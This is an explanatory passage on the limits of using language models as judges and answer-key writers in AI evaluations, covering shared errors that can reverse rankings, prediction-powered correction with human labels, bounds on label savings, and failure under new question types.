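MANTRA looked for shared mistakes because automatic checks can't detect them. When these mistakes are in the answer key, a model that repeats them scores higher than one that answers correctly, as happens with a key built on an agency's own mistaken assessments.

Errors that a model shares with the judge can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a judge's own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the key, and 80 of them are right. Model K gets the same 80 questions right and five more, while model L gets the same 80 right and 15 more. L is more accurate, with 95 right answers to K's 85. But K repeats 15 of the judge's errors and L repeats only five, so K scores 95 against the key and L scores 85.

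| | Truly correct | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model K | 85 | 95 |
| Model L | 95 | 85 |

Model K repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes and is marked correct on them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the effect is still large. When Dorner, Nastl and Hardt used answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B, which were 79 per cent correct, as the key for a well-known multiple-choice test, the ranking of the ten leading models changed substantially.

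Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, their average mark is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore only as reliable as about 1.8 independent judges. Using a more capable judge doesn't solve the problem by itself either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, such as favouring longer answers, and found that even strong models were often affected, although newer judges may do better.

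Researchers can easily build such a loop by accident. *AutoSciBench* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to write scientific tasks, and each model also attempts the tasks it is revising. A model that gets a scientific method wrong when writing a task may make the same mistake when solving it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own data. People scored only 15 of the 54 items in its answer key, and a model adjusted to match those people scored the other 39. All the models came from one family, so the researchers could not tell which faults were specific to that family.

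When a language model writes an answer key, a calculator or a logic program can check it independently because neither shares the model's training. A source document can also serve as a check, but only if the document is right.

### Questions with nothing to look up

Li and colleagues also tried AutoBencher without privileged information, having GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions from memory. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both got every question right, and the median model scored 95 per cent, so the test could no longer separate strong models. The perfect scores show only that the two models' answers matched the ones GPT-4 Turbo had produced from memory.

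This problem is harder when the question is about an adversary's intentions. Suppose a model has to write a question about why a general moved a brigade to the border. No article or program contains the answer, so the model's answer key can only be a guess based on what generals usually intend. A tested model trained on the same books would probably give the same answer and get full marks, even if the general had an unusual plan.

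The writer could instead invent the general, as trainers invent the plots of their exercises. Li and colleagues point out that some tasks are easier in one direction than the other. For example, it is easier to decide that a fictional general is bluffing and write 30 reports to fit than to work back from the reports to the bluff. But the reports will reflect the writer's idea of how people bluff, and a model with training similar to the writer's may find that easier to recognise than a real bluff.

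An agency that replays its own archive could also have a machine write the questions. A person would choose the reports that later proved correct and give them to the machine as privileged information. *Aligning Autoresearch* tried a similar division of labour, in which a person writes a detailed specification and chooses the material the agent may use.

### Correcting a judge with a few human marks

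A tester can often use a flawed judge if they measure its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that combines many cheap machine labels with a few reliable human ones.

Suppose a model judge marks 82 per cent of 10,000 answers as correct. Experts then check another 400 answers that the judge has also marked.

| | Judge says correct | Judge says wrong | Total |
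|---|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 296 | 8 | 304 |
| Really wrong | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The judge wrongly gives credit on 32 answers (8 per cent) and wrongly withholds it on 8 (2 per cent), so its marks are 6 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 6 from 82 gives an estimate of 76 per cent.

In symbols, let Y be 1 if an answer is really correct and 0 if it is not, and let f be the judge's mark on the same scale. Whatever the judge's faults, the following is always true of the averages over all answers:

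Average of Y = average of f − average of (f − Y)

The 10,000 machine marks give a precise estimate of the first average on the right, and the 400 checked answers give an estimate of the second. The two samples are separate, so the variances of the estimates add up:

Standard error = √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

Here n is 400 and N is 10,000. The difference f − Y is 1 for 8 per cent of answers, −1 for 2 per cent and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The variance of f is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.1476. The standard error is therefore

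√(0.0964/400 + 0.1476/10,000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The human labels alone would give √(0.76 × 0.24/400), or 2.1 points. Matching 1.6 points without the judge would take about 713 human labels, so the judge has done the work of 313.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82% | 81.2–82.8% |
| 400 human labels alone | 76% | 71.8–80.2% |
| Both together | 76% | 72.9–79.1% |

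The judge alone has by far the narrowest interval, but its estimate is off by 6 points. More machine marks would hardly improve the combined estimate, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels. Even with unlimited machine marks, the combined estimate would be only about as precise as one from 757 human labels alone.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge wrongly gave credit to 15 per cent of answers and wrongly denied it to another 15 per cent, the variance of f − Y would be 0.30, more than the 0.18 for the human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its marks are less informative. In the main example, the best weighting raises the value of the 400 labels from 713 to about 780.

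The tester also needs a separate correction for each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The judge above passes 97.4 per cent of correct answers and 33.3 per cent of wrong ones. At those rates, a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent would score 94.2 per cent. Subtracting 6 points would lower that to 88 per cent, about 7 points below the model's true accuracy. The rates may also differ between models, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

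### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, asked how much any such correction could save. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited machine marks, n human labels can be worth at most

n/(1 − ρ²)

The quantity ρ² is the share of the variation in the true marks that the judge's marks explain, and human labels have to account for the rest.

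The main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's marks are right no more often than the tested model's answers. The tester can therefore save at most half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, and a judge makes 100 mistakes marking the answers. The judge helps most if it flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 correct ones. Half of its flags are then false alarms, ρ² is about 0.495, and the labels are worth as much as 1.98 times as many labels without the judge. The judge would help less if some of its mistakes were missed errors.

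In ordinary cases the gain is further below the limit. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a judge correctly marks 90 per cent of its right answers and 90 per cent of its wrong ones, adding the judge's marks makes 400 human labels worth at most about 535. As with the nuclear classifier, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that a judge is good, because a judge that marked every answer from this model correct would agree with experts 95 per cent of the time.

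The result rests on several assumptions:

- The tester chooses the answers for human checking at random.
- The human labels are correct.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method uses only the marks, not the content of the questions.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

The last assumption fails for some tasks. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is far easier than solving one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. But checking an estimate of missile stocks is probably no easier than making one.

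Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in human labels were below the limit in almost all of their tests, even when a stronger model judged a somewhat weaker one. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily than others rarely increased the savings. The invented judge above fits this pattern. It is right on 90 per cent of the answers it marks, and the model it judges is right on 76 per cent of questions, so the limit does not apply. Even with the best weighting and unlimited marks from the judge, each human label is worth only 2.03 labels used without the judge.

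Filling a map of 120 cells, with a margin of error of 5 points in each cell, took 59,040 expert hours at two hours per question. If the judge were no better than the tested model, it could save at most half of those hours, which would leave about 18 years of work for one person.

### Why old answers cannot correct new questions

The correction also assumes that the checked answers come from the same mix of questions as the rest. Suppose analysts start asking about a new type of drone about which the judge has little information. The judge still marks 82 per cent of the model's answers correct, but it now marks wrong answers correct much more often.

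| | Old query types | New query type |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct | 82% | 82% |
| Credit wrongly given | 8% | 30% |
| Credit wrongly withheld | 2% | 2% |
| True accuracy | 76% | 54% |

If all 400 checked answers are of the old types, the tester will subtract 6 points and report 76 per cent for the drone questions, which is 22 points too high. Checking more old answers would make this wrong figure look more precise. With 2,500 machine marks on drone questions, raising the number of checked answers from 400 to 4,000 would cut the stated margin of error from 3.4 points to 1.8 without correcting the figure.

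A tester can't see the problem in the judge's own marks, because the judge passes 82 per cent of answers in both columns. If analysts change how often they ask each old type of question, the tester can adjust by reweighting the checked answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some changes of this sort, but reweighting can't help with a type of question that has no checked answers.

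The only remedy is for the tester to check some of the new answers. Checking 100 would give an estimate of about 54 per cent, with a margin of error of 10 points. The judge's marks on these questions are so unreliable that using them would barely narrow the margin.
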